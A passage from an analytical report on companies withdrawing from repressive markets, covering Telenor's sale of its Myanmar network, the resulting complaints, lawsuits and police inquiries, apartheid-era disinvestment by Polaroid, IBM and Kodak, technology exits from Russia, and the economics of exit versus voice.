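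Wærsted called the sale "the least bad option". She argued that no owner could protect the company's customers from a regime willing to use force. Deletion would have taken a long time, the army would probably have noticed, and somebody could have recovered the data. The data centre was in an area under martial law, and Telenor told the contact point that employees who deleted records could have faced execution without trial. Jørgen Rostrup, the head of Telenor's Asian business, ruled out both closure and deletion for the same reason in the company's *We cannot make our employees in Myanmar delete data and break the law*.

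There was a strong case against the mass deletion demanded in February 2022. By then the foreign managers could not leave the country and the army was watching the sale. Local technicians would have borne the danger of carrying out an order from Oslo.

The critics also objected to the buyer, M1, and to the lack of help for customers. Isedua Oribhabor of Access Now said in *Telenor’s exit from Myanmar leaves behind safety and human rights questions*, "This isn't a withdrawal, it's a disposal". M1 was a major shareholder in a tower company that served Mytel, the military's own mobile operator. The human rights group Fortify Rights (2021) pointed to M1's past cooperation with the governments of Sudan and Syria. An online petition against the sale gathered more than 170,000 signatures within days and called for relicensing, deletion or a shutdown instead (Global Voices, *Myanmar activists oppose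 sale of Telenor telecom to military-linked firm*, 2022).

A better buyer might not have helped, because the army could require any buyer to accept a local majority owner. Telenor could have abandoned the sale when it learned of this requirement, but it would still have owned a network in Myanmar, and its managers would still have been unable to leave.

Telenor is most open to criticism for not helping its customers protect themselves. It could have told them in Burmese, in general terms and without mentioning any particular order, what a phone company records and how to leave fewer traces. Telenor did publish an explanation of call records on its group website in July 2021, and it cites its digital skills training. The contact point found that this training did not teach people how to protect themselves against government requests for their data, and that customers at particular risk received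 no assistance.

### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a departing firm

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They are not legally binding on companies, but the OECD's guidelines follow them closely. Under the principles, a firm should determine whether it causes an abuse, contributes to it or is only linked to it through a business partner. A firm that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help to repair it. A firm that is only linked to the harm, and has too little influence over the partner to stop it, should try to gain more influence before it considers leaving.

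A firm should assess the decision to leave separately. A firm that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and should accept any damage that staying does to its reputation, finances or legal position. When it cannot address every risk at once, it should start with the most severe, whoever faces them.

The Dutch research organisation SOMO argues in *Telenor's exit from Myanmar* that a company leaving a country should examine the risks of the exit itself, consult the people affected in good time and take independent advice. Even after a sale, the company remains responsible for repairing harm it contributed to before it left.

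The principles do not say how a firm should choose between its staff and its customers. Telenor argued that an employer may not give an instruction that puts an employee's life at direct risk. Its critics replied that customers' lives were at risk too. Much of the dispute was about whether Telenor could have helped customers without endangering its staff.

### The complaint to the contact point

SOMO filed a complaint with the Norwegian contact point on 27 July 2021 on behalf of 474 civil society organisations in Myanmar, which stayed anonymous for their safety. They alleged that Telenor had not properly assessed the risks of the sale, consulted those affected or disclosed enough. According to SOMO's *Myanmar citizen files data protection complaint against Telenor*, a Telenor customer in Myanmar also asked Norway's data protection authority to halt the transfer of records. Neither complaint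 stopped the sale.

The contact point accepted SOMO's complaint in September 2021 and stressed its urgency. But Telenor asked to postpone mediation for the safety of its people, and the two sides first met formally in Stockholm in June 2022, after the new owners had obtained the data. The delay may have been necessary, but it meant that the process could no longer protect anyone from the transfer.

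In Stockholm the two sides agreed that a company must assess the human rights risks of a sale, and that every option Telenor had considered carried severe risks. They also agreed to explore a fund to help people whose digital traces put them in danger. SOMO's side later proposed that Telenor pay $180 million into the fund for secure communications and emergency grants. That was $10 per former customer and 1.7 times the sale price. Telenor thought the fund should only make people more aware of digital risks, and it objected that the proposal went beyond what they had agreed (Telenor 2024). The mediation collapsed that spring.

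The two sides reached a similar impasse over the 734 local employees. SOMO's side said former staff faced harassment for having worked for Telenor but did not trust its internal auditors to keep their names secret. Telenor offered pseudonyms, encrypted calls and meetings in Thailand. A consultancy it hired found no new risks to the staff.

In December 2025 the contact point concluded that Telenor's checks had fallen short of the OECD guidelines. It found that protecting employees was a core duty, but that Telenor was wrong to always put them first without weighing the danger to others. It also found that Telenor should have reassessed the sale when the army demanded a local majority owner, and should have put human rights conditions in the contract. The only detailed post-coup human rights assessment that Telenor gave the contact point covered abandonment and insolvency, not the sale.

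Telenor (2025) rejected several of these conclusions and complained that the contact point had ignored confidential evidence about safety. The contact point could not accept evidence that the complainants were not allowed to see, so its judgement that the danger to staff did not always outweigh other concerns is plausible but not fully tested. Its finding that Telenor should have prepared for a return to military rule is better supported, because Telenor acknowledged that it had no exit strategy before the coup. With more time, Telenor might have arranged evacuations, trained customers or kept less data, though its licence limited how much it could delete.

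### The courts and the police

The contact point cannot order compensation. In April 2026 the Justice and Accountability Initiative, a Swedish non-profit led by the Myanmar exile Ye Lin Myint, sued Telenor in Norway on behalf of customers whose data the company had handed over. The suit covers at least 1,253 people unless they opt out, according to B.T.'s *Domstol åbner for søgsmål mod Telenor i sag om data til militærstyre* (2026). The claim is for about 100,000 Norwegian kroner each, roughly 125 million in all. A district court let the case proceed in September, and by mid-October Telenor had appealed, arguing that the case does not meet the conditions for a class action.

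In the week of that ruling, Norwegian police searched Telenor's headquarters and made the company a formal suspect in two investigations. Andersrød (2026), in *Myanmar-saken*, reports that the criminal police suspect Telenor of aiding crimes against humanity by giving customer records to the army between the coup and the sale. The security police suspect it of breaking sanctions law by selling the interception equipment without the foreign ministry's permission.

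Telenor said that it had "no real choice" and that no individual was under investigation, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). The company had left Myanmar partly because switching on the equipment would breach sanctions. Norwegian police were now investigating whether selling it had also breached them.

The investigation could take years. In *Tror etterforskningen av Telenor Myanmar kan ta flere år*, Seglsten (2026) compares it with the case of the oil company Lundin, which was reported for complicity in war crimes in 2010 and was still awaiting judgment in September 2026. Norway's parliament has opened its own inquiry, but the government, Telenor's majority owner, has refused to disclose its discussions with the company to parliament, according to Digi.no's *Fakta om Telenors virksomhet i Myanmar*.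 In late November, Ye Lin Myint told Flamman (*Telenor lämnade Myanmar*) that attempts to settle with Telenor had failed and that his group was waiting.

### Ooredoo, Telia and MTN

Ooredoo, a Qatari company and the only other foreign-owned mobile operator in Myanmar, stayed about two years longer than Telenor and said much less in public. In September 2022 it agreed to sell to Nine Communications, a little-known Singapore company that Zhang describes as linked to the junta, and the sale closed in 2024. In 2025 campaigners accused the renamed operator, U9, of helping the regime install a national censorship and surveillance system. They also named ATOM and other operators. The equipment came from Geedge, the Chinese company that replaced Sandvine in Pakistan. Telenor and Ooredoo took different approaches but sold to similar buyers, probably because the army had the final say over both sales.

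Telia, the Swedish operator formerly called TeliaSonera, had faced a related problem in Central Asia and the Caucasus. In 2012 Swedish television reported that its subsidiaries gave security services direct access to their networks. A bribery scandal in Uzbekistan followed. In 2015 Telia announced that it would leave the region to concentrate on its Nordic and Baltic business, and in 2017 it agreed to pay authorities in several countries $965 million over the bribery. Corruption and difficulty getting money out of these countries mattered at least as much as surveillance, so Telia's exit is only partly a principled withdrawal.

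MTN of South Africa had even less control over its exit from Syria. In 2020 it said it would leave the Middle East to concentrate on Africa. In February 2021 a Syrian court placed its subsidiary under the guardianship of the chairman of a minority shareholder with ties to President Assad's circle. That August MTN gave up the business, calling the conditions intolerable. This was close to a seizure, which falls outside the definition of a principled withdrawal.

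| Departing operator | Country | Completed | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telia | Tajikistan | 2017 | Aga Khan Fund for Economic Development |
| Telia | Azerbaijan | 2018 | State-owned company |
| Telia | Uzbekistan | 2018 | State agency |
| Telia | Kazakhstan | 2018 | Kazakhtelecom, controlled by the state |
| MTN | Syria | 2021 | Court-appointed guardian |
| Telenor | Myanmar | 2022 | M1 Group and Shwe Byain Phyu |
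| Ooredoo | Myanmar | 2024 | Nine Communications |
| MTN | Afghanistan | 2025 | M1 Group |

The Aga Khan Fund, a development investor, was probably the most reputable of the buyers, but it could not keep people connected when the Tajik authorities cut off the internet in the Gorno-Badakhshan region from November 2021 to March 2022. In Kazakhstan, the government shut down the internet nationwide during the protests of January 2022, when the state controlled the former Telia network. The authorities had also blocked connections there before Telia left.

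Who owns a network matters most where officials have to ask the operator for data, because the operator can demand a written order, refuse some requests and publish how many it receives. In much of Central Asia, security services are connected directly to the network and don't need to ask, so a sale changes less. Turning on interception equipment of the kind Telenor kept switched off would have moved Myanmar towards this direct access.

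The clearest common loss is public information about government demands. Zhang works for Ranking Digital Rights, which scores companies on their treatment of users. She found that no local successor in the cases she examined had continued the departing company's reports on these demands. MTN's exits from Syria, Yemen, Afghanistan and Guinea alone affected 20 million subscribers. Some subsidiaries had published little to begin with. Without the reports, outsiders can hardly tell whether a new owner complies with more government demands than the old one did.

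### Did the Telenor case change anything?

Guidance on leaving has become more detailed since the coup in Myanmar. The UN Development Programme issued advice on business in conflict zones in 2022, and in 2023 the UN human rights office urged companies to plan for a possible exit when they first enter a country. Telenor cites these dates in its defence, since companies were not formally expected to plan their exit before entry when it arrived in 2014.

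Telenor's exit probably contributed to this advice, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had led more than a thousand companies to consider how to leave, and would have created demand for such advice anyway. The contact point's own ruling is easier to attribute to the case. The contact point recommends that Telenor plan how it would leave a new market before entering it, and that sellers write human rights conditions into the sale contract. The ruling is not binding, but such proceedings can lead to lawsuits, according to the law blog Eye on ESG.

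Telenor drew a similar lesson in 2023, when its published internal review recommended discussing evacuation and responsible exit before entering a market. It had a chance to apply that lesson when it sold its Pakistani network, an exit that was mainly commercial but raised the same question about users. Telenor Pakistan received 102 orders to shut down internet services in 2024 and obeyed 90. On 31 December 2025, Telenor Pakistan passed to Pakistan Telecommunication Company, which is 62% state-owned and publishes no report on such orders.

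Telenor has also moved to part-ownership in Asia by merging its Thai and Malaysian businesses with local firms. Zhang quotes a memo from Telenor's own panel of human rights experts, which says shared ownership lets the company stay while "reducing exposure to political instability". A minority owner is less responsible for how the business responds when a government demands data, but also has less power to refuse. The merged Malaysian company kept several of Telenor's human rights commitments but stopped publishing figures on government requests.

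## When many firms left together: South Africa and Russia

Telenor and Ooredoo left Myanmar about two years apart, and each sold a working network to a buyer the army would accept. In South Africa in the 1980s and in Russia after February 2022, hundreds of foreign companies left within a few years. A joint withdrawal ought to work better than a single company's, because a customer that can easily replace one supplier may struggle to replace half of its suppliers.

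How much better depends on the suppliers that stay. Suppose companies with a combined market share S leave, and everyone else can raise output by at most a proportion g. The replacement rate is then

r = g(1 − S) ÷ S, with a ceiling of 1

The table gives the results if the remaining suppliers can produce up to 25% more.

| Combined share of the companies that leave | Replacement rate | Fall in total supply |
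|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | None |
| 20% | 1 | None |
| 40% | 0.38 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 38% |
| 80% | 0.06 | 75% |

If departing companies take their capacity with them and their rivals find it hard to expand, a company with a tenth of the market achieves nothing by leaving alone, but five companies of that size leaving together cut supply by more than a third. However, many of the companies that left South Africa sold their businesses as going concerns, and a software company can serve extra customers at almost no cost. Where either condition fails, r can stay close to 1 however many companies leave.

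### Polaroid and the passbooks

Under apartheid, Black South Africans had to carry "passbooks", identity documents that controlled where they could live and work. In 1970 Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, two Black employees at Polaroid's American headquarters, discovered that the company was selling its products in South Africa. Polaroid's ID-2 system could photograph a person and produce a sealed identity card in about a minute. Hunter and Williams demanded that the company leave South Africa completely, and in October they called for a worldwide boycott.

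Polaroid sent four employees, two Black and two white, to South Africa, and on their advice it decided to stay there under new conditions. Facing History's *What Is Ethical?* reprints the newspaper advertisement that announced this "experiment" in January 1971. Under it, Polaroid's local distributor, Frank & Hirsch, would stop selling to the government, raise the pay of its non-white staff and train them for better jobs. Polaroid would spend part of its South African profits on Black education. Polaroid later fired Hunter and Williams.

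Jelonnek (2019) recounts that Thomas Wyman, a Polaroid senior vice president, admitted to a congressional committee in 1971 that owners of ID-2 machines could still get film indirectly despite the company's ban on government sales. Ten Polaroid employees who defended the company that year said 65 of the machines had been sold in South Africa, 13 of them to the military. They estimated that 10% of passbook photographs were on Polaroid film, though taken with other cameras.

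It is uncertain whether officials ever made passbooks with the ID-2 itself. Unterhalter (1972) wrote in *The "Polaroid Experiment" in South Africa* that a government department was using the equipment to photograph Black South Africans for passbooks. Jelonnek looked for a passbook in the ID-2 format and found none. Polaroid film probably ended up in some passbooks, but large-scale use of the ID-2 is unproven.

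The experiment ended in November 1977, when the *Boston Globe* reporter Robert Lenzner revealed that Frank & Hirsch had been selling to the government after all. According to GBH Openvault's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*, Polaroid cut all business ties with South Africa on 21 November, becoming the first major American firm to leave for political reasons. The UN Security Council had imposed a compulsory arms embargo on the country on 4 November, and in February 1978 the US government banned exports to the South African military and police. The UN embargo probably made Polaroid's decision easier, though it did not cover film.

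The passbook system lasted until 1986. If the 10% estimate was right, the government needed other film for one passbook photograph in ten, and it could buy that film from several companies. The exit can have had very little effect on the system Hunter and Williams wanted to stop.

Polaroid may have had more influence through the experiment it abandoned. *The World Is Watching* (2006) argues that the experiment led other American companies to question their presence in South Africa, inspired student campaigns at Harvard and elsewhere, and influenced the Sullivan Principles. Leon Sullivan, a Black Baptist minister from Philadelphia, published these principles in 1977 as a code for American employers. Companies that signed agreed to desegregate their workplaces, pay equal wages for equal work and train Black staff for skilled and managerial jobs. The code closely resembled Polaroid's plan, but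 Sullivan had joined the board of General Motors in 1971 and urged the company that spring to leave South Africa, so he did not need Polaroid to draw his attention to the subject.

### IBM sold its business and Kodak cut off supply

IBM resisted leaving South Africa for years. In 1985 its director of information, Siegel, wrote in *IBM's Policy* that the company could leave with very little financial sacrifice, since South Africa brought in less than 1% of its revenue, but that the right thing was to stay and press for equality. In October 1986, the day after General Motors announced its own exit, IBM announced that it would sell its South African subsidiary.

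IBM sold its South African business to Information Services Management (ISM), a new company set up for the benefit of IBM's South African employees, and lent it the money for the purchase. According to Tech Monitor, the business was worth $200 million a year and very profitable, and IBM agreed to supply equipment for at least three years and spare parts for five. South African History Online calls this divestment "in name only". The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that IBM opposed a 1988 proposal by church groups and other shareholders that it stop selling to ISM.

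ISM soon merged with the local company that sold mainframes made by Hitachi, IBM's Japanese rival, partly to raise money to repay IBM's loan, Tech Monitor reported. There were later reports that IBM would let the supply agreement lapse, which would have left the mainframe market to Hitachi. Any break in supply was temporary, since the successor company was still the only supplier of IBM products when IBM returned to South Africa and bought 24% of it, according to Tech Monitor. South African customers, including the state, therefore kept using IBM machines, and the replacement rate was about 1 because IBM's own products replaced those it had stopped selling directly.

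In November 1986 Kodak did what IBM's critics wanted and announced that it would close its South African business and that no Kodak company would ship products there after 30 April 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Kodak to Pull Out of S. Africa, Cut Off Sales* contrasted this with the exits of more than 20 other American companies, which had kept their products on sale through licences. But The Press (1986) cited analysts' estimates that Kodak's South African sales had fallen by 40% to 50% in two years. Kodak's film was also easy to replace, since Fuji of Japan and Agfa of West Germany could still sell there.

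Kodak's 466 employees in South Africa, most of them not white, lost their jobs and received severance pay, while IBM's employees kept their jobs and gained a share in the profits. Kodak returned in 1994, shortly before the first election open to all races, and expected to employ 15 to 20 people by midyear.

The exits of GM and IBM did not set off a rush to leave. The Los Angeles Times' *Exits by GM, IBM Spur No S. Africa Stampede* (1986) found other firms, such as the oil company Chevron, still arguing that they did more good by staying. Between 1983 and 1987, 151 American companies left and 159 were still operating afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *National Education Divests Itself of S. Africa Subsidiary*. Britain had far more companies there. In *The South African Disconnection* (1988), the Anti-Apartheid Movement counted 53 withdrawals in 1986 and 1987 and 234 British parent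 companies that remained, and complained that many of the sold subsidiaries kept their old owners' technology and product ranges.

### What the 1986 law added

Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto on 2 October 1986, less than three weeks before the General Motors and IBM announcements. The law banned new American investment in South Africa and imports of its steel, coal, uranium, textiles and farm products. It did not require companies to leave, so IBM and Kodak went further than they had to. It did require American employers with 25 or more workers in South Africa to follow a code much like the one Sullivan had introduced as a voluntary standard nine years earlier, or lose government help with their exports. Sullivan had given up on his code by June 1987, when he called on all American companies to leave.

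The law also banned sales of computers to agencies that enforced apartheid. Japan imposed the same ban in the same year, while Britain and the European Community banned sales of "sensitive" equipment to the police and army (Kaempfer and Lowenberg, *Sanctioning South Africa*, 1989). Hitachi therefore faced a limit on sales to the police that it would not have faced if IBM had simply left. But the rule did not cover banks, mines or most of the rest of the economy.

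Kaempfer and Lowenberg were sceptical of sanctions in general. They argued that lobbying in the countries imposing sanctions determined what was restricted, and that seven of the nine restricted categories were imports, several of which competed with protected industries in those countries. The computer ban fits their account less well. They accepted that it was meant to directly raise the cost of enforcing apartheid, and attributed its appeal to its symbolic value to campaigners.

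A change in tax law seems to have influenced Mobil more than years of campaigning did. At the end of 1987, Congress stopped American companies from deducting the tax they paid in South Africa from their tax bills at home. Mobil, the largest American company still in South Africa, cited the change when it sold its business there in 1989.

### What disinvestment did to the economy

Campaigners hoped that shareholder pressure would make it expensive for companies to stay, but the evidence on share prices suggests that it did not. *Divestment, investment sanctions, and disinvestment* (Kaempfer, Lehman and Lowenberg, 1987) found that the shares of companies active in South Africa did not seem to suffer compared with those of other companies. A study by the Boston Company, an investment firm, had found the opposite, with a "South Africa free" portfolio doing much better between 1984 and early 1986.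 The three economists attributed this result to the study's method, which gave large companies the most weight. The South Africa group contained several big oil companies whose shares were weak because the oil price was falling.

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan's *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999) used an event study. This method estimates how a share normally moves with the market and then looks for an unexplained jump when news arrives:

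abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a and b describe how the share behaved before the news. If investors had expected a boycott or an exit to matter, the share price should have jumped or dropped on the announcement. The study found little discernible effect, either on companies and banks with South African operations or on South African financial markets, and concluded that investors treated the boycott as a sideshow. It attributes this to how little business companies had in South Africa, which also made leaving cheap for IBM.

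Share prices reflect only what investors expect to happen to profits, so these studies cannot show whether the exits demoralised the government or encouraged its opponents. They also do not cover every form of pressure. Kaempfer and colleagues note that some American cities refused contracts to firms active in South Africa, and that the investment bank Salomon withdrew partly because of the threat of losing municipal business.

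Disinvestment could even have helped white South Africans, who were the likely buyers when foreign companies sold in a hurry. The country had two exchange rates, an ordinary one for trade and a much cheaper one, the "financial rand", for buying and selling assets. If a dollar was worth 2 ordinary rand or 3 financial rand, an exporter could sell goods worth 200 rand for $100 and use the money to buy 300 rand's worth of a departing company's property. Kaempfer and colleagues concluded that compulsory disinvestment could have unpredictable and sometimes perverse effects on apartheid.

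The economists Ronald Findlay and Mats Lundahl reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1986. In their model, campaigns against investment work like a tax, so foreign investors stay only if they earn a higher return, which requires wages to fall. Because Black and white workers' labor is complementary, white workers can protect their pay only by letting more Black workers into industry, which weakens apartheid. The outcome depends on how much power white workers had and how they used it, which is hard to test.

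The exits may also have removed the better employers first. Feigenbaum and Lowenberg (1988), in *South African Disinvestment*, found that companies with many institutional shareholders were more likely to take part in fair employment programmes and more likely to leave. If local buyers dropped those programmes, the change of ownership left Black employees worse off.

Foreign banks did more damage than any manufacturer. In the summer of 1985, during a state of emergency, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks quickly did the same. By 1 September the government had suspended repayments on most of the country's foreign debt. Chase acted because lending had become too risky, not on principle, but the episode shows why other firms may not replace those that leave. Each bank's departure made the remaining loans less safe, so no other lender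 wanted to step in, whereas IBM's departure made the market more attractive to Hitachi.

### Before Russian sanctions required it

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, companies left Russia much faster than they had left South Africa. *Peer Conformity and Competition* (Davis, Li and Miyano, 2023), which surveyed Japanese managers within three months of the invasion, argues that companies followed one another's lead while governments were still debating how far sanctions should go. Technology suppliers were among the earliest to act, and most began with a step that did not affect existing customers.

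| Supplier | Early step in 2022 | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Ericsson | Halted deliveries in February, suspended all business in April | Some licensed software and support, until it left at the end of the year |
| Nokia | Halted deliveries in March, announced its exit in April | Support to keep networks running, while it wound down |
| Microsoft | Stopped new sales in March | Service to existing customers |
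| Amazon Web Services | Stopped opening accounts in Russia and Belarus in March | Service to existing customers |
| Google Cloud | Stopped taking new Russian customers in March | Service to existing customers |

The two Nordic companies left only partly by choice. On 25 February the European Union restricted exports of advanced technology to Russia, including some telecoms equipment, though it let governments license supplies for civilian networks. Ericsson and Nokia could probably have kept a smaller business going under such licences. Their full exits therefore count as principled withdrawals under the definition used here, but sanctions had already removed much of the business they gave up.

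The software companies had more choice. A business customer in Moscow could lawfully rent most Microsoft products for nearly two years after the invasion. Microsoft voluntarily stopped renewing Russian companies' licences at the end of September 2023. In December 2023 the EU banned the supply of business management and industrial design software to Russian companies and the Russian state, and in March 2024 Microsoft began cutting business customers off from dozens of cloud products. The United States imposed a similar ban in September 2024. Suppliers' own decisions had mainly stopped new sales, and much of the service that existing customers depended on ended only when the law required it.

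Some governments did not want technology firms to cut Russia off completely. Two American companies that carry internet traffic between countries, Cogent and Lumen, stopped serving Russia in March 2022. Access Now and other groups warned Washington that cutting Russians off from the internet would help the Kremlin control what they read. In April the US Treasury issued a licence that explicitly allowed internet communication services to continue. Nokia said it kept supporting its Russian customers while it wound down its business there because Western governments were worried that the networks would fail and that Russians would lose access to outside information.

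### Mobile networks without Ericsson and Nokia

Russia's mobile networks were a good test of joint withdrawal. Ericsson and Nokia had together supplied close to half of the country's base stations, the radio equipment on masts, Reuters reported in December 2022. In the table at the start of this section, the withdrawal of firms with that share would cut supply by more than a third. Industry sources told Reuters to expect slower downloads, more dropped calls and longer outages, and the editor of a Russian telecoms publication warned that coverage might eventually shrink to the big cities, as in the late 1990s.

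Operators still run 4G across Russia, partly because the equipment already on the masts kept working after its makers left, as the wiretapping systems did. The withdrawal has done more to stop the networks from improving than to shut them down. Russia still had no nationwide commercial 5G network in 2025, several years after most rich countries got one. The exits were one cause, but the military's reluctance to give up the most useful radio frequencies had been delaying 5G since before the war.

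Recent measurements of mobile speed or reliability in Russia are weak evidence of how the suppliers' departure affected networks, because an outage in 2025 was far more likely to result from a government order than from a missing Ericsson part. From May that year, Russian authorities repeatedly switched off mobile internet in whole regions, saying that this made it harder for Ukrainian drones to navigate. Top10VPN, a website that tracks shutdowns, counted about 37,000 hours of them in Russia in 2025, more than in any other country.

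Chinese suppliers replaced the Nordic ones more slowly than sceptics might have predicted. Huawei, the largest of them, reportedly stopped taking new orders from Russia for network equipment in 2022 because it feared further American sanctions. In consumer phones, where the legal risk was lower, Chinese brands made up about two-thirds of sales by the second quarter of 2022, according to the Russian retailer M.Video-Eldorado. American law therefore made more difference to r than the number of Western companies that left. The Russian government has responded by ordering base stations from domestic manufacturers, which will take years to produce enough of them.

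Nokia's exit also left surveillance equipment behind, as its earlier business in Iran had. *The New York Times* reported in March 2022, citing leaked documents, that Nokia had for years helped connect the network of MTS, Russia's largest operator, to SORM, the system the security service uses to listen to calls and read messages. Nokia replied that it did not make or operate SORM and that networks everywhere must meet such legal requirements. Its departure did not disconnect the system.

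### Parallel imports, unlicensed copies and Russian clouds

At the end of March 2022 the Russian government legalised "parallel imports", the import of genuine goods without the brand owner's permission. Traders bought products in countries such as Turkey, Kazakhstan and China and sold them on. The trade ministry put parallel imports for 2022 at more than $20 billion. Customers paid more, waited longer and got no support from the manufacturer, so the goods were worse value even where they fully replaced the lost supply.

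Software can be copied, so it does not have to be smuggled into a country. In July 2022 the newspaper *Kommersant* reported that Russian web searches for pirated versions of Windows had risen by 80% to 250% since the invasion, and for Excel by 650%. Searches are an imperfect measure of installations. Piracy was also common before the invasion. BSA, the software industry's lobby group, estimated that 62% of the software on Russian computers in 2017 was unlicensed. Microsoft could stop taking payments and, to some extent, providing updates, but it had never controlled most of the copies in use. Windows still ran on the great majority of Russian desktop computers in 2025, the year Microsoft's Russian subsidiary announced that it would file for bankruptcy.

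Cloud services give the seller more control, because the software runs on the seller's machines. When Microsoft turned off an online product in 2024, the customer lost it, and the obvious substitutes were Russian services from companies such as Yandex, Cloud.ru (part-owned by the state bank Sberbank), Rostelecom and Selectel. The Russian market for cloud infrastructure grew by roughly a third in both 2023 and 2024, according to the consultancy iKS-Consulting. But it had been growing fast before the war, and Amazon and Microsoft probably had only a small share of it, because they had never had data centres in Russia.

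The Kremlin had wanted for years to replace foreign software. In March 2022 President Putin ordered operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks, to stop using it by the start of 2025. Many missed the deadline, which suggests that the quality and cost of the replacements were a greater obstacle than their availability. Russian users of large business systems such as Germany's SAP could find domestic products, but moving years of records to them was slow and expensive. The switch was costly for the Russian economy, but it also gave Russian developers the protected market that the government had failed to create for them, and put more companies' data within the security services' reach.

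### Why the counts of departures disagree

Estimates of the share of companies that left Russia range from under a tenth to about half. A Yale research team led by Jeffrey Sonnenfeld kept the best-known list. *Private sanctions* (Hart, Thesmar and Zingales, 2024) cites it for the claim that more than 1,000 companies, employing over a million Russians, chose to leave within a few months. The Yale team publicly disputed the University of St.Gallen's low figure, objecting that the sample included Russian-owned businesses registered in the EU, which had no reason to leave. St.Gallen stood by its researchers. Most of the difference between the estimates comes from what each list counts.

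| Source | Companies covered | What counted as leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | Mostly large, well-known companies | Announcing a withdrawal or a cut in business | Over 1,000 |
| University of St.Gallen | 1,404 EU and G7 companies with Russian subsidiaries | Selling at least one subsidiary by late November 2022 | Under 9% |
| Wellhausen and Zhu | Foreign-owned companies in ownership records | Changing owner or becoming inactive within 18 months | About a third |
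| KSE Institute, 2026 | Foreign companies that it tracks | Suspending or ceasing operations | 1,373 |
| KSE Institute, 2026 | The same companies | Completing a sale or liquidation | 565 |

Microsoft would have counted as leaving on the Yale list in 2022 but as staying in a register of companies in 2025. In the KSE figures, 565 of the 1,373 companies that announced a suspension or exit, about 41%, have finished the process. PoliSciData's *One-Third of Foreign Firms Exited Russia Within 18 Months* summarises the study by Wellhausen and Zhu, which has the broadest coverage because it includes small companies unknown to campaigners. But about a quarter of foreign firms closed or changed hands each year before the war. At that rate, roughly 35% would have done so within 18 months anyway, so the one-third figure alone does not show that the war increased departures.

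The Russian government has also made it harder for foreign companies to sell their businesses and has taken more of the proceeds. From October 2024, a company from a country Russia calls unfriendly had to sell at a discount of at least 60% and pay the state 35% of the market value. The seller of a business worth $100 million would receive at most $40 million and pay the state $35 million, keeping at most $5 million. Late leavers transfer most of the value of their assets to Russian buyers and the Russian budget, much as hurried sellers in South Africa lost value through the financial rand. The state took less from companies that left before these rules.

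### Whether people want exits that change nothing

Companies left Russia partly because they thought customers, staff and shareholders expected it. Hart and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 Americans to test this. Each respondent imagined being a customer, employee or shareholder of a company that refused to leave Russia, and said whether they would stop buying from it, resign or sell their shares. The researchers randomly varied what this would cost the respondent and whether it would hurt the company.

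When it cost them nothing, 66% of respondents would break with the company. The share fell to 53% at a cost of $100 and to 43% at $500. Many of those told that their decision would have no effect on the company were still willing to pay. The researchers valued this purely moral motive at an average of about $250 a person. Telling people that their action would hurt the company made shareholders more willing to act but had no clear effect on customers or employees.

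In the experiment, "no effect" meant that one person's boycott would not affect the company. Respondents were not told that the company's departure would make no difference to Russia or the war, so the survey does not directly test support for futile exits. The nearest evidence is that 61% agreed that doing business in Russia was like being an accomplice to the war and that a company should cut its ties "whatever the consequences".

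Respondents gave up nothing by answering hypothetical questions, so the researchers added several checks. Respondents could donate 50 cents, about 16% of their pay for the survey, to Ukrainian relief, and 18% did. The results held when the researchers excluded people who had agreed to break with the company but did not donate. Their calculation that McDonald's was right to accept a $1.4 billion charge for leaving is more doubtful. It multiplies $250 by 72 million customers and workers around the world to get $18 billion, but many of those people live in countries that took no side in the war, and the survey did not include them.

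If customers punish a company for staying but give little attention to what its exit achieves, the company has more reason to announce a departure than to cut off supply. IBM's sale of its South African business in 1986 satisfied the American press, though ISM kept selling IBM computers there. Only church groups and a few other shareholders kept asking about the supply contract.

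## Threatening to leave: encryption and data laws

A threat to leave a country may achieve more than leaving, provided that the government believes the threat and wants the company to stay. The government can still avoid any harm from the departure by dropping its demand, whereas once the company has left, giving way can gain it nothing except perhaps the company's return. In 2010 Google warned that it might have to close its Chinese offices, but Beijing did not value its presence enough to give way. Since 2020 most such threats have concerned laws on encryption and customer records.

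### Exit, voice and a vote

Albert Hirschman worked out much of the reasoning in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He noticed that the Nigerian railways kept giving bad service even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight. The customers who cared most about quality, and were most likely to complain, had moved to the lorries. Exit had weakened voice, and managers felt no pressure because the state made up the lost income. Managers can also ignore customers who cannot leave. Hirschman concluded that complaints work best when managers know customers could leave, but customers have some reason, which he called loyalty, to stay and argue first.

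*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) formally models part of this argument. (Hart and Zingales also worked on the survey of Americans about companies that stayed in Russia.) In the model, some companies harm outsiders. Customers and investors care about their own money and, to varying degrees, about everyone else's welfare, and they judge their actions only by the results. They can use exit, by boycotting a company's products or selling its shares, or voice, by voting as shareholders to make the company stop.

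Other people partly undo an exit, so the replacement rate applies to buyers as well as sellers. When investors who object to a company sell their shares, the price drops and investors who don't object buy more. Similarly, when customers stop buying a product on principle, it gets cheaper and others buy more of it.

In a simplified example, a company has 100 equal shareholders and sells 100 units a year, each of which does $2 of harm to outsiders. It could end the harm for $100, or $1 per shareholder. Anna owns one share and buys one unit, which is worth 50 cents more to her than its price. She values a dollar of other people's welfare at 5 cents. If she boycotts the product, other customers buy half of what she gives up, so harm falls by $1.

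| Anna's choice | Cost to her | Gain to others | What that gain is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast the deciding vote to end the harm | $1.00 | $200 − $99 = $101 | $5.05 |
| Boycott the product | $0.50 | $1 | $0.05 |

Anna votes to end the harm but doesn't join the boycott. Someone who valued a dollar for other people at only one cent of their own money would still vote as she does, but only someone who valued it at more than 50 cents would boycott.

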